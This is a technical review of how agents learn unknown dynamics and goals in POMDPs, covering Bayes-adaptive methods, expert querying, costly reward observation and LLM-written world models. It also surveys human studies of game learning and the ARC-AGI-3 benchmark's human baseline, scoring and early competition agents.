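Researchers have tested several methods by having an agent learn a small POMDP by acting in it. Because the experimenter wrote the problem, they can calculate the reward a fully informed agent would earn and compare the learner's reward with it. The experimenter usually also tells the agent which states, actions and observations exist, so the agent only has to learn the probabilities and rewards. Good results in these simulations are therefore little evidence of whether an agent could construct its own state space, as an agent new to an ARC-AGI-3 game must.

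### Learning the dynamics when the goal is known

In 2007 Ross and colleagues tested their Bayes-adaptive POMDP on the tiger problem. The agent knew the payoffs and knew that listening doesn't move the tiger, but it didn't know how accurately it heard. Its prior held five counts for a correct growl and three for a wrong one, an expected accuracy of 62.5 per cent, but the true accuracy was 85 per cent. An agent that kept to this prior would be too cautious, because it would need to hear five more growls from one door than from the other, rather than two, to be 90 per cent sure where the tiger is.

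The agent played 100 episodes, planning three steps ahead and carrying its counts from each episode to the next. It never found out for certain where the tiger had been, because this model's belief update uses observations but not payoffs. It could still learn how accurate its hearing was from how often growls agreed. Two growls in a row come from the same side with probability 0.745 if hearing is 85 per cent accurate, and 0.531 if it is 62.5 per cent accurate. Hearing that is wrong 85 per cent of the time would produce the same agreement as hearing that is right 85 per cent of the time, so the agent can distinguish them only because its prior favours correct hearing. Over 1,000 simulations, both the average return and the estimated accuracy improved with experience.

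An exact belief soon covers too many possible histories to store, so Ross and colleagues compared three ways of keeping only a few. One draws a random sample, another keeps the most probable histories, and a third keeps those that best preserve the belief's estimated value. On the tiger problem, the last two worked well with two histories, while random sampling did worse even with 64.

The choice mattered more in Follow, a problem where a robot has to keep up with one of two people in an open area. The robot can tell them apart only by how they move, and at each step it has a 20 per cent chance of not seeing the person. It earns 1 for being in the same cell as the person and loses 20 if the person gets three cells away. The robot knew everything except the two people's habits. Its prior gave the second person a 30 per cent chance of stepping east, for example, when the true figure was 80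 per cent. A robot that kept the 16 histories most useful for estimating value learned these habits and improved its return. A robot that kept 64 random histories did no better than if it had never updated its prior. Both had the same prior and the same opportunities to learn, so the second robot failed because of the histories it discarded.

Ross and colleagues added a larger problem, RockSample, in 2011. A robot on a three-by-three board collects samples from two rocks, each of which may be good (worth 10) or bad (worth −10). It can check a rock from a distance with an imperfect sensor. The researchers gave the robot a model of its own movement but not the sensor's accuracy at each distance. After about 50 episodes, it earned as much reward as a robot given the true accuracies.

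The robot learned this quickly partly because it had been told that the sensor's accuracy depends only on distance and is the same for good and bad rocks, so each check taught it about the sensor's accuracy for every rock at that distance. Ross and colleagues also varied the prior. When they centred it on the true accuracies, with errors of up to 0.25 either way, the average return passed 6.3 within 30 episodes, close to its final level. A prior equivalent to 16 correct readings and one wrong one made the robot trust its sensor too much, and it needed about 80 episodes to recover. These tests show that experience can correct wrong parameter values, but not what happens if the assumed structure is wrong, for instance if the accuracy depends on the light and not on distance.

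Looking a few steps ahead is not always enough, and exhaustive search quickly becomes too slow with depth. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, replaces exhaustive search with sampling. Before each move, the agent draws a state and a set of counts from its belief and simulates an episode. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, mostly choosing actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. It then takes the action with the highest average return. On the tiger problem, with the same misleading prior, the method came close to the best possible return with about half a second of planning per action. It consistently beat the planner Ross and colleagues used.

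The larger test used a computer network in which machines fail at random. The agent loses 1 for checking a machine, 20 for rebooting one, and 10 per step for each failed machine. With three machines, the agent started with transition probabilities that were wrong by about 0.15, and its returns improved over 100 episodes. With six machines, there are 64 states and 55,744 counts. The older planner could look only one step ahead, which is too little for this problem. Tree search ran 4,096 imagined episodes in under five seconds and averaged a return of about −198. A faster variant reached about −190 in under three seconds.

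In the six-machine test, however, the agent began with accurate counts, so the result shows that tree search can plan with a very large model, but not that it can learn one. Katt and colleagues explain that wrong counts would have made the comparison uninformative, because a better planner comes closer to the best policy for the wrong model.

### Asking an expert when mistakes are risky

The agents in these experiments always knew the reward function. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, made the dynamics, observation probabilities and rewards all unknown, and never showed the agent a reward. The agent could ask an expert which action to take, but each question carried a penalty. The expert knew the true model and everything the agent had done and seen. This approach suits people who know what they want a machine to do but can't express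 it as a number.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent draws 50 complete POMDPs from its prior, each with its own dynamics, observation probabilities and reward function, and solves each one approximately.
2. At every step, it works out what it would believe about the hidden state if each model were true, and how much each action would lose compared with that model's best action.
3. It averages these losses over the models. If even the safest action has an expected loss greater than the price of a question, it asks the expert and does what the expert recommends. Otherwise it acts on its own.
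4. After an answer, it gives more weight to the models that would have recommended the same action.
5. After every 100 interactions, it draws new models. It samples a plausible sequence of hidden states, counts the transitions and observations in it, and draws new dynamics from those counts. It makes new reward functions by randomly varying the prior or the average of its earlier ones. It then weights each model by how well it agrees with all the expert's answers so far.

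The average in step 3 is the Bayes risk of action $a$:

$$BR(a) = \sum_i w_i \big[\,Q_i(b_i, a) - Q_i(b_i, a_i^*)\,\big]$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of model $i$, $b_i$ is the belief about the state under that model, and $Q_i(b_i, a)$ is the return from taking $a$ and then acting optimally. Because $a_i^*$ is the best action under model $i$, the risk is never positive, and its magnitude is the expected loss.

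Suppose a robot at a junction has two remaining models, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Under the first it should turn left and would lose 8 by turning right, and under the second the reverse is true. The expected loss is $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ for turning left and 5.6 for turning right. The penalty for asking an expert is 1, so the robot asks, and the expert says "left". Doshi-Velez and colleagues allow for a 30 per cent chance that a good model disagrees with an answer, so the weights become proportional to $0.7 \times 0.7$ and $0.3 \times 0.3$, or 0.845 and 0.155. Turning left still has an expected loss of 1.24, so the robot would ask again at a similar junction. After a second "left", the expected loss falls to 0.58 and the robot turns left without asking.

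The tests used six standard problems with 2 to 26 states, including the tiger problem and Follow. Each problem had ten runs of 5,000 interactions. The baseline was a passive agent that learned the dynamics in the same way and always took the action with the smallest expected loss, but couldn't ask questions. The rewards of the agent that could ask stayed roughly constant throughout, at first because the expert was choosing its actions and later because it had learned, and it generally asked less over time. By the end, its rewards exceeded the passive agent's by 60 on the tiger problem and 125 on a grid of 25 states. On Shuttle, the passive agent nearly caught up.

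These gaps arise because the passive agent had no evidence about the goal. It observed no rewards and received no answers, so after 5,000 interactions it was still drawing its reward functions from the prior. Better use of the same kind of evidence also helped. The corresponding gaps were only 16.4 and 80.6 in the first version of the method, presented in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement* by Doshi, Pineau and Roy.

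Learning the reward function was the hardest part. Each answer from the expert rules out reward functions under which another action would have been better, but many others remain, and the agent has to solve a POMDP to check each one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that they could learn dynamics for problems larger than their 26-state one, but that learning the rewards from answers alone was becoming intractable. Calculating the Bayes risk also assumes that all uncertainty about the model will be resolved after the next step, so an agent that follows it may listen for the tiger but never takes an ordinary action to learn about the rules or the goal. It relies for that on an expert, who would not be available to the player of an unfamiliar game.

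### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent can observe any reward, but each observation subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from its return. Rewards it doesn't observe still count, as they do in a monitored MDP. In a medical trial, for example, the treatments may be cheap while each evaluation by a doctor costs £5,000, so at some point another evaluation is no longer worth the money.

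Schulze and Evans (2018) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* why the usual ways of exploring fail here. An optimistic agent acts as if its favourable model were certain, so it has no reason to observe a reward it can already predict, and never does. Posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) fails for the same reason. A Q-learner compares each action with and without observing the reward, finds that observing always lowers the return by $c$, and stops doing it.

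Krueger and colleagues began with bandits, problems with a single state and several actions, or arms, that give random rewards. In an ordinary bandit, an agent can spend many rounds comparing two arms with nearly equal average rewards, because choosing the worse one loses little. When the agent loses a fixed amount each time it observes a reward, telling such arms apart loses much more. The worst-case loss over $n$ rounds grows as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$, so for 10,000 rounds it is on the order of 464 instead of 100, ignoring constants. The best strategy is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good, because if an observation isn't worth the deduction now, it will be worth even less later, when the agent has the same information and fewer rounds left in which to use it.

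An agent can't decide when to stop by valuing one look at a time, because a single result rarely changes its mind about which arm is best. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many looks in a row, $\hat m$, it would take to make the second-best arm appear as good as the best. The agent keeps paying while

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha L,$$

where $L$ is the loss it expects over the remaining rounds if it commits to the best-looking arm now, and $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how readily it pays. If changing its mind would take 40 looks at a price of 2, for example, it pays only if $\alpha L$ is more than 80. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best competing method, but it was more reliable across prices. The competitors included methods that ignored the price and sometimes did badly as a result.

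With more than one state, the agent also has to decide where to observe rewards, since each observation carries a penalty. Suppose it must make nine forced moves and then choose between two final ones. Its actions can't change the first nine rewards, so only the last two are worth observing. If the choice comes first and the forced moves follow, all the later rewards matter. The agent needs to know the dynamics to tell these cases apart, and it can learn them without penalty because it always sees where its actions lead. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best agent sometimes learns the dynamics before it learns anything about the rewards.

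Schulze and Evans treat both the reward function and the dynamics as unknown, and the agent incurs a penalty each time it observes a reward. They model the problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP in which unobserved rewards appear as blanks. An existing tree-search method for such problems observed far too few rewards. Its simulated episodes ended with a simple policy that made no use of newly observed rewards, so observing them seemed worthless. The agent then didn't observe real rewards either, and the simple policy, which learned only from real rewards, didn't improve. Schulze and Evans fixed this by letting the policy learn from simulated rewards too, and by averaging several simulated episodes before estimating the value of an observation. The new version was nearly optimal on small bandits and MDPs, and on larger random MDPs it beat a Q-learner with special rules for when to observe rewards.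 It also ran into obstacles to scaling up.

An agent in a monitored MDP can't always choose to see its rewards. Parisi and colleagues, who gave the example of a corridor with two coins where an optimistic agent fails, proposed a method that separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent sometimes seeks out the state-action pair it has tried least, even if it expects no benefit from it, and otherwise follows the best policy it knows. They proved that this method finds an optimal policy even when the agent can't always see its rewards, and it outperformed earlier methods on a set of small test problems.

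Mohammedalamen and Bowling let their plant-watering robot learn to predict rewards from the ones it had seen and use the predictions where nobody was monitoring it. The robot reached nearly optimal policies in problems that the paper's formal definition classes as unsolvable. This is possible because the definition allows a hidden reward to be anything, while a learned predictor relies on similar situations having similar rewards. That assumption acts as a prior and can be wrong, and in some cases the robot behaved badly because it extended rewards to situations where they didn't apply.

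### Programs proposed by a language model

Counting transitions state by state takes a lot of experience. A short program can express a rule that covers thousands of states, such as "moving into a wall does nothing", but there are far too many programs to try them all. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, use a language model to suggest likely ones. Their system, POMDP Coder, starts with ten human demonstrations and code that defines the possible states, actions and observations. The language model writes one program each for the starting state, the dynamics, the observations and the reward. The system runs each program on the recorded data, shows the language model cases that the program got wrong and asks it to fix the program. A planner then uses the programs to act, and each new episode adds to the data.

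The measure of success is coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which a program gives a probability above zero. Curtis and colleagues chose it because other measures led to more overfitting and gave the language model less intelligible feedback. Coverage is a weak test of probabilities. In the tiger problem, a program has perfect coverage whether its agent hears correctly 85 or 55 per cent of the time, although the two accuracies call for very different amounts of listening. Coverage is stricter for a reward program that always predicts a single value, because the prediction has to be exactly right.

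The simulations covered the tiger problem, RockSample and five small grid worlds in which the agent has to reach a green square, in some cases past lava or a locked door. Over five runs of ten episodes each, POMDP Coder matched or beat every baseline. The baselines included an agent that copied the demonstrations, one that counted transitions in a table, and a language model that chose each action directly. The first two couldn't handle starting positions missing from the demonstrations, and the language model often got stuck in loops.

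Curtis and colleagues also removed each source of data in turn. Without its own experience, the agent walked into lava, because the demonstrators had avoided it and the programs didn't include the danger. Without demonstrations, the agent often failed to discover what the key was for, since it rarely used the key when acting at random. The full system therefore depended on people who already knew how to reach the goal, and on seeing all the hidden states after each episode.

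Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, removed the second of these requirements. Their system, Pinductor, is never given the hidden states. To test a set of programs, it generates many possible starting states, runs each forward with the actions the agent took, and compares the predicted observations with the recorded ones. Each simulated state gets a weight proportional to $e^{-d/\kappa}$, where $d$ is the distance between the predicted and recorded observations and $\kappa$ sets how much error to tolerate. A set of programs scores well if the states that are likely under those programs also predict what the agent observed. The language model then revises the programs, guided by the score, examples of failures and a list of situations in which earlier versions disagreed.

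Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder, although it had less information. It was also competitive with deep reinforcement learning systems that had played 330 times as many episodes. The tests included the same kinds of grid world, a partly hidden stacking problem and versions of Minesweeper.

However, the data constrain the reward function less than the dynamics. Pinductor's main score depends only on how well the programs predict observations, so two candidates with the same dynamics and different reward functions get the same score. A wrong reward program is detected only if the language model acts on the list of failures. Six and colleagues added a term for predicted rewards only in Minesweeper. In the other problems, the choice of goal depends more on what the language model already assumes, and a green square is a familiar sign for a goal in a grid world.

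The agent also received a description of the task, labelled objects and actions, and ten recordings that Six and colleagues had chosen to cover the informative parts of each problem. Giving the classes in the code meaningless names had no detectable effect, but performance fell as the researchers withheld more information about what things mean. Performance also depended on how capable the language model was. The agent did need less experience, but largely because it had prior knowledge that fits these problems. That knowledge would help much less in an environment without familiar labels or instructions.

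## How people learn games without instructions

People bring prior knowledge to a new game, as does the language model in Six and colleagues' agent. One way to measure how much this knowledge helps is to remove the cues it depends on and see how much slower people become.

### Removing visual cues from a game

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a browser game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They told players to finish as fast as they could using the arrow keys, but did not tell them what they had to do to finish. The game gave a reward only at the end. The researchers also made several versions with the same layout and shortest route, and a different group of 120 people played each one.

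| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
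| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | about 20 | 40 |

With plain blocks, players can't tell which one is the key, but they can still see a few distinct things worth visiting. The decoys hide that too. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations (things that stand out matter, and things that look alike behave alike) are more important than specific knowledge, such as what keys are for. The totals support this, but the versions that test the general expectations each hide two things. Plain blocks add 2.5 minutes to the original time, and decoys add another 3.4. Disguising the empty space adds 2.9 minutes, and making every platform and ladder look different adds another 2.9. Each kind of knowledge clearly saves time, but the ranking is less certain than it looks from the totals.

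When all the cues were gone, many players gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard this version is for most people.

To check whether the altered games were simply visually harder, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on altered versions of a smaller game. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised space did not significantly change how many interactions the agent needed. It needed nearly twice as many when similar things no longer looked alike, perhaps because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption of similarity.

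The order in which people visited objects gives some evidence about their goals. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 did. Dubey and colleagues take this to mean that the pictures let people infer what the game would reward. But a player who goes for the key first has guessed a rule (doors need keys) as well as a goal (get through the door), and the experiment can't separate the two.

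Prior knowledge can also mislead. Players took longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and assumed that the princess was the goal. This seemed so plausible that they went straight to her without testing an alternative, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

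ARC-AGI-3's designers banned recognisable pictures but kept distinct objects that behave consistently, so its games are closer to the plain-block version than to the version that took 20 minutes.

### A model that infers rules and winning conditions

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) studied 300 people on 90 small games. Each person played six, so 20 people played each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between players so they had no consistent meaning. Players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar, that there were several levels, and that they should try to figure out how each game worked. They typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions.

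The researchers also wrote a program called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) to learn the same games. Its modelling part describes a game in a simple language by specifying how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game in a win or a loss. EMPA treats all descriptions as equally probable at first, then updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule according to how well each one predicts what has happened so far. A description becomes much less probable if it fails to explain a collision, and impossible if it wrongly predicts a win or a loss. With ten types of object there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible descriptions, so EMPA learns about movement, contact and endings separately instead of listing every description.

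The goal is by far the smallest part of this problem, because EMPA considers only endings of the form "no objects of this type remain". For a game with ten object types, it has only ten possible winning conditions to consider. If the last blue block disappears and the level continues, EMPA can rule out "remove all the blue blocks". The sample ARC-AGI-3 game, in which a level ends when no blocks are left, nearly fits this form. EMPA cannot express a goal such as arranging pieces in a pattern.

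EMPA's exploring part chooses experiments by trying to produce every contact it hasn't yet seen. EMPA assumes that a given pair of object types always interacts in the same way, so a single contact is very informative. After it picks something up, it tests its own contacts again, since a key may change what a door does. Once it learns that it can remove objects of some type, it tries to remove them all to see whether that wins the game. It therefore has to learn a rule before it can test the corresponding goal.

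The planning part simulates sequences of actions in the most probable description and looks for one that carries out an experiment or wins the game. Wins are rare, so it also gives credit for partial progress. If the goal is to collect all the diamonds, a simulated state scores higher when fewer diamonds are left, and slightly higher when the player is closer to the next one.

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

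$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}.$$

A player who wins four of five levels in 800 steps, for example, scores $0.8 \times 4/800 = 0.004$. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning system that trains a neural network by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those. In a puzzle called Bait, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 to solve two and hadn't solved the rest after a million. Rainbow, a newer system of the same kind, did no better on average.

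This comparison shows how much prior knowledge helped in 2021, not which method learns better from scratch. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, knew which object it controlled and which were walls, and searched a space of descriptions written in the same language as the games. DDQN started from images with none of this knowledge, and after 1,000 steps, when most people had finished, it was still acting mostly at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't regard DDQN as a serious account of human learning. Their tests of EMPA with some of its parts removed are more informative. When they replaced its planned experiments with random exploration, EMPA failed on many games because it never reached a state that could reveal the goal.

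*Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later compared language models, EMPA and DDQN with 32 people who had learned similar games in a brain scanner, with 60 seconds for each level. The people solved 75 per cent of the levels they attempted. The study compared how many steps people and programs took to win each level for the first time, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. The distance from people was 0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro (the closest language model), 0.49 for EMPA and 3.07 for DDQN. The language models had no hand-written list of possible rules, but their prompt included general hints about grid games.

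After winning once, people tend to repeat what worked, while EMPA may keep looking for other ways to win. Tsividis and colleagues explain that EMPA has no prior information that games almost always have exactly one winning condition. People seem to assume this, so they can skip many tests.

### The human study behind ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation tested its games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, taking 427.9 hours in total. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants.) Participants received no game-specific instructions, only the list of available actions and the same short prompt as the AI systems. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level.

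Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Staff asked players to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes (8.1 for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones), so people who failed had usually stopped well before the limit. Participants received $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for each game they finished. The Foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort.

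About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Designers revised games that failed this test. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. A hard game could also pass fairly easily by luck. If only one person in ten could finish a game, it would still have a 26 per cent chance of passing with ten testers.

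ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games show how far this is from average performance. Players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35, and in 15 of the 25 games fewer than half of the players finished. The Foundation deliberately made the public games easier than the private ones, so the average for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The first ARC benchmark, which uses static puzzles, shows the same gap. *H-ARC* (2024) found that 790 of the benchmark's 800 public tasks were each solved by at least one person, while average accuracy on the evaluation half was 64.2 per cent.

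People can learn much of a game without finishing it. The ten best players of bp35 all completed at least six of its nine levels, so they must have understood a good deal about it. In ft09, two of ten players completed no levels. They may have misunderstood the controls, the rules or the goal, but we can't tell which from the number of levels completed.

### Scoring against a human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems by Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI system completes it in $a$, its score for the level is

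$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

If people need 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores $(10/100)^2 = 0.01$, or 1 per cent. Squaring penalises wasted actions more heavily than a simple ratio would. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Thinking and using software tools don't count as actions.

The formula in the Foundation's paper, $\min(1.15,\ h/a)^2$, caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.3225, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current official documentation, squares the ratio first and then caps the score at 1.15. *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), two papers on agents for these games, both report that the official scoring software uses the second version.

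Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \ell\, S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \ell}\right).$$

The first term prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on others. If it completes four of five levels, it can't score more than $10/15$, or 66.7 per cent. The final RHAE score is the average over all games.

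The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. With an even number of players, it is the higher of the two middle values. On hard levels, this means the baseline reflects an unusually successful minority. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their two action counts. When ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a model used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96 per cent of levels, that median includes only people who finished. Testers earned their bonus for finishing, not for using fewer actions, so they might have used fewer if they had been paid to.

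An average person would therefore score well below 100 per cent. OpenAI (July 2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Someone who matched the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, took twice the baseline number of actions on the fourth and never finished the fifth would score $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or 46.7 per cent.

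Scores from before 14 April 2026 aren't directly comparable with later ones. Until then, the baseline was the second-best player's performance, and the score for each level was capped at 100 per cent. ARC Prize found that one lucky early choice could set a baseline that others were unlikely to match, and that a single weak level could pull down an otherwise excellent score. It put the average effect of changing these rules at only half a percentage point. But it also released new versions of 15 games on the same day, and *Workspace Optimization* calculates that their baselines rose by 11.3 per cent in total.

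### Separating rule learning from goal inference

The experiments so far show that people use expectations about objects, similarity and the usual aims of games, and that they learn much more slowly without the cues that support some of these expectations. But time and action counts don't separate the effort of learning the rules, inferring the goal and carrying out a plan. Someone who takes 200 actions on a level may have understood the goal immediately and struggled with the controls, or learned the controls quickly and struggled to work out the goal.

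Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, measured rule learning separately. They had 517 people explore small grid worlds with no reward or goal. Participants could restart a world at any time and decided when they had seen enough. They then had to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, or reach a stated target. Participants did substantially better than the five AI models tested in 2025. So people can learn dynamics without a goal, at least when they know what kind of test is coming.

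None of these studies ran the opposite test, in which people know all the rules but not the goal. (*DiG-bench* (2026) varies whether a language model gets the rules.) The nearest evidence comes from *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, in which Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 completed games from 64 people. A language model labeled the recordings, and people checked samples of the labels.

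On 79 occasions, players said they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation for it. On 57 occasions, they hadn't determined the goal of the level, though in 36 of these they had at least one candidate in mind. The counts don't show that goals are easier to infer than rules, because each game has about 13 rules to learn while each level has only one goal, and because players don't say everything they think.

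The recordings show more clearly that people work on both problems at once. Players were pursuing a goal or subgoal in 47.2 per cent of their actions and only gathering information in 9.1 per cent. Another 28.4 per cent served both purposes, as when a player tried to join two shapes partly to see what would happen. The reward-free method of Jin and colleagues, by contrast, finishes exploring before it receives a goal. When players sought information, they were testing a specific guess about half the time and trying something unfamiliar without a guess in 40.6 per cent of cases.

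In about a quarter of the games, players compared something on the screen to something familiar, such as a teleport pipe from the Mario games. But they correctly recognised only 4 per cent of mechanisms before seeing them in action, and on average they recognised a mechanism 91 actions after first triggering it. Players seem to have used prior knowledge more often to come up with ideas to test than to work out the answer straight away.

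These figures cover only successful players, because Liu and colleagues excluded games in which the player gave up or ran out of time. The sample therefore leaves out people who never worked out the goal. The researchers also asked players for detailed commentary and told them that speed was less important, which may have changed how the players explored. Their list of mechanisms includes some goals. For example, the study counts one player's guess that a green location was the place to reach as early recognition, in the same total as guesses about how objects behave.

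## Agents that search blindly or keep written guesses

People playing ARC-AGI-3 games usually have a goal in mind, even while they are still learning the rules. The programs that ranked highest in the first competition on these games had no goal and tried huge numbers of actions until a level happened to end. Other early programs used a language model to write guesses about the rules and the goal in English. This can take far fewer actions, but it works only if the agent can find out when a guess is wrong.

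### Search without a goal hypothesis

The competition ran for 30 days in the summer of 2025, before the full benchmark came out. Entrants practised on three public games, and the organisers tested eight entries on three private ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that StochasticGoose came first with a score of 12.58 per cent and Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71 per cent.

Dries Smit wrote StochasticGoose in two weeks at Tufa Labs, an AI research group. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an interview with the team, he said ordinary reinforcement learning didn't suit these games because the only reward comes from finishing a level. Players never return to a finished level, so an agent can't try several routes and learn which is best. Smit first tried a form of curiosity, in which a model predicts the next frame and the agent explores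 wherever the predictions are poor. He couldn't get this working in time, so he assumed instead that any action that changes the frame is worth exploring.

Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the documentation for the code, describes a program that uses a small neural network to estimate from the current frame how likely each action is to change it. The possible actions are pressing a key or clicking on one of the 4,096 cells. The program picks an action at random, favouring those with high probabilities, and then trains the network on what happened. It stores up to 200,000 distinct pairs of frame and action, and at each new level it clears them and resets the network. In vc33, a game played by clicking, the program made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned where clicking has an effect.

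StochasticGoose therefore learns only whether a given action will change a given frame, which is a fact about the dynamics, and learns nothing about the reward function. It uses a changed frame as a proxy for success, though the change may have little to do with success. Smit said that the organisers later altered the games to make his method less effective. In the preview, an action with no effect left the whole screen unchanged. In the full benchmark, the bar showing the remaining time moves even when an action has no effect, so a changed frame no longer shows that the action did anything useful.

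Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, builds a map of the frames it has seen and the actions that connect them. It drops actions that lead in a circle or change nothing. When it finishes a level, it works back through the map, labels each frame with its distance from the win, and trains a network on these labels to rank later actions. It therefore learns something about success, but only after it has reached a win by chance.

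Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe a more systematic search that involves no training:

1. The program divides each frame into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one thing to click, so it doesn't have to try every cell.
2. It ignores strips that look like status bars, because a moving counter would make every frame look new.
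3. It sorts the patches into five groups by how much their size, shape and colour suggest a button.
4. It tries the untested actions in the most promising group. If the current frame has none left, it takes the shortest known route to a frame that does. When it runs out of such frames, it adds the next group.

In five full-length runs, this search finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. The official run on the private games finished only 12 levels because of a bug. The program didn't mark an action as tested if the action reset the game, so it could keep choosing it forever.

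The search stores the dynamics as a table with an entry for each frame and action, which limits how far it can get. In ls20, one of the public games, the player has to reach a goal while the key, a figure in the corner of the screen, matches the figure on the goal. According to *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), the two figures must match in shape, colour and orientation, and certain floor tiles turn the key or change its colour or shape. The search finished level 1 in a median of 124 steps and level 2 in about 3,200, but it never finished level 3, where colour first matters. The key has four orientations and four colours, so each position of the player can occur there with 16 different keys instead of four, and the search has to visit each combination separately. The last level also hides part of the map, but the method assumes that the agent sees everything.

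### Many levels, low scores

The ranking counted finished levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. ARC Prize also published an early version of its action-efficiency score, which gives a very different impression from the ranking.

| Program | Method | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
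| Blind Squirrel | Maps frames, then learns distances to a win | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Graph search (Rudakov and colleagues) | Tests untried actions systematically | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

Tomas Engine crashed often and finished only one level, but it scored slightly more than the graph search did for finishing 12. That score doesn't show that the language models of 2025 understood the games well. Rudakov and colleagues gave a random agent 4,000 actions per game, about as many as Fluxonian took, and it finished six private levels to Fluxonian's five.

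Under RHAE, the benchmark's current score, blind search would do much worse. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of vc33. The graph search took a median of 69,000, which would score $(50/69{,}000)^2$, or about 0.00005 per cent. In an official test, a run that long would be cut off before it finished the level, because the ARC Prize Foundation now stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level.

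Random exploration can also hurt an agent that has better ways to choose its actions. *OPINE-World*, a later system that writes a program to model each game, scored 65.97 with its own exploration method and a limit of 400 actions per game. Under the same limit, it scored 52.96 without that method and 39.49 when the method was replaced with a 10 per cent chance of heading for a random object.

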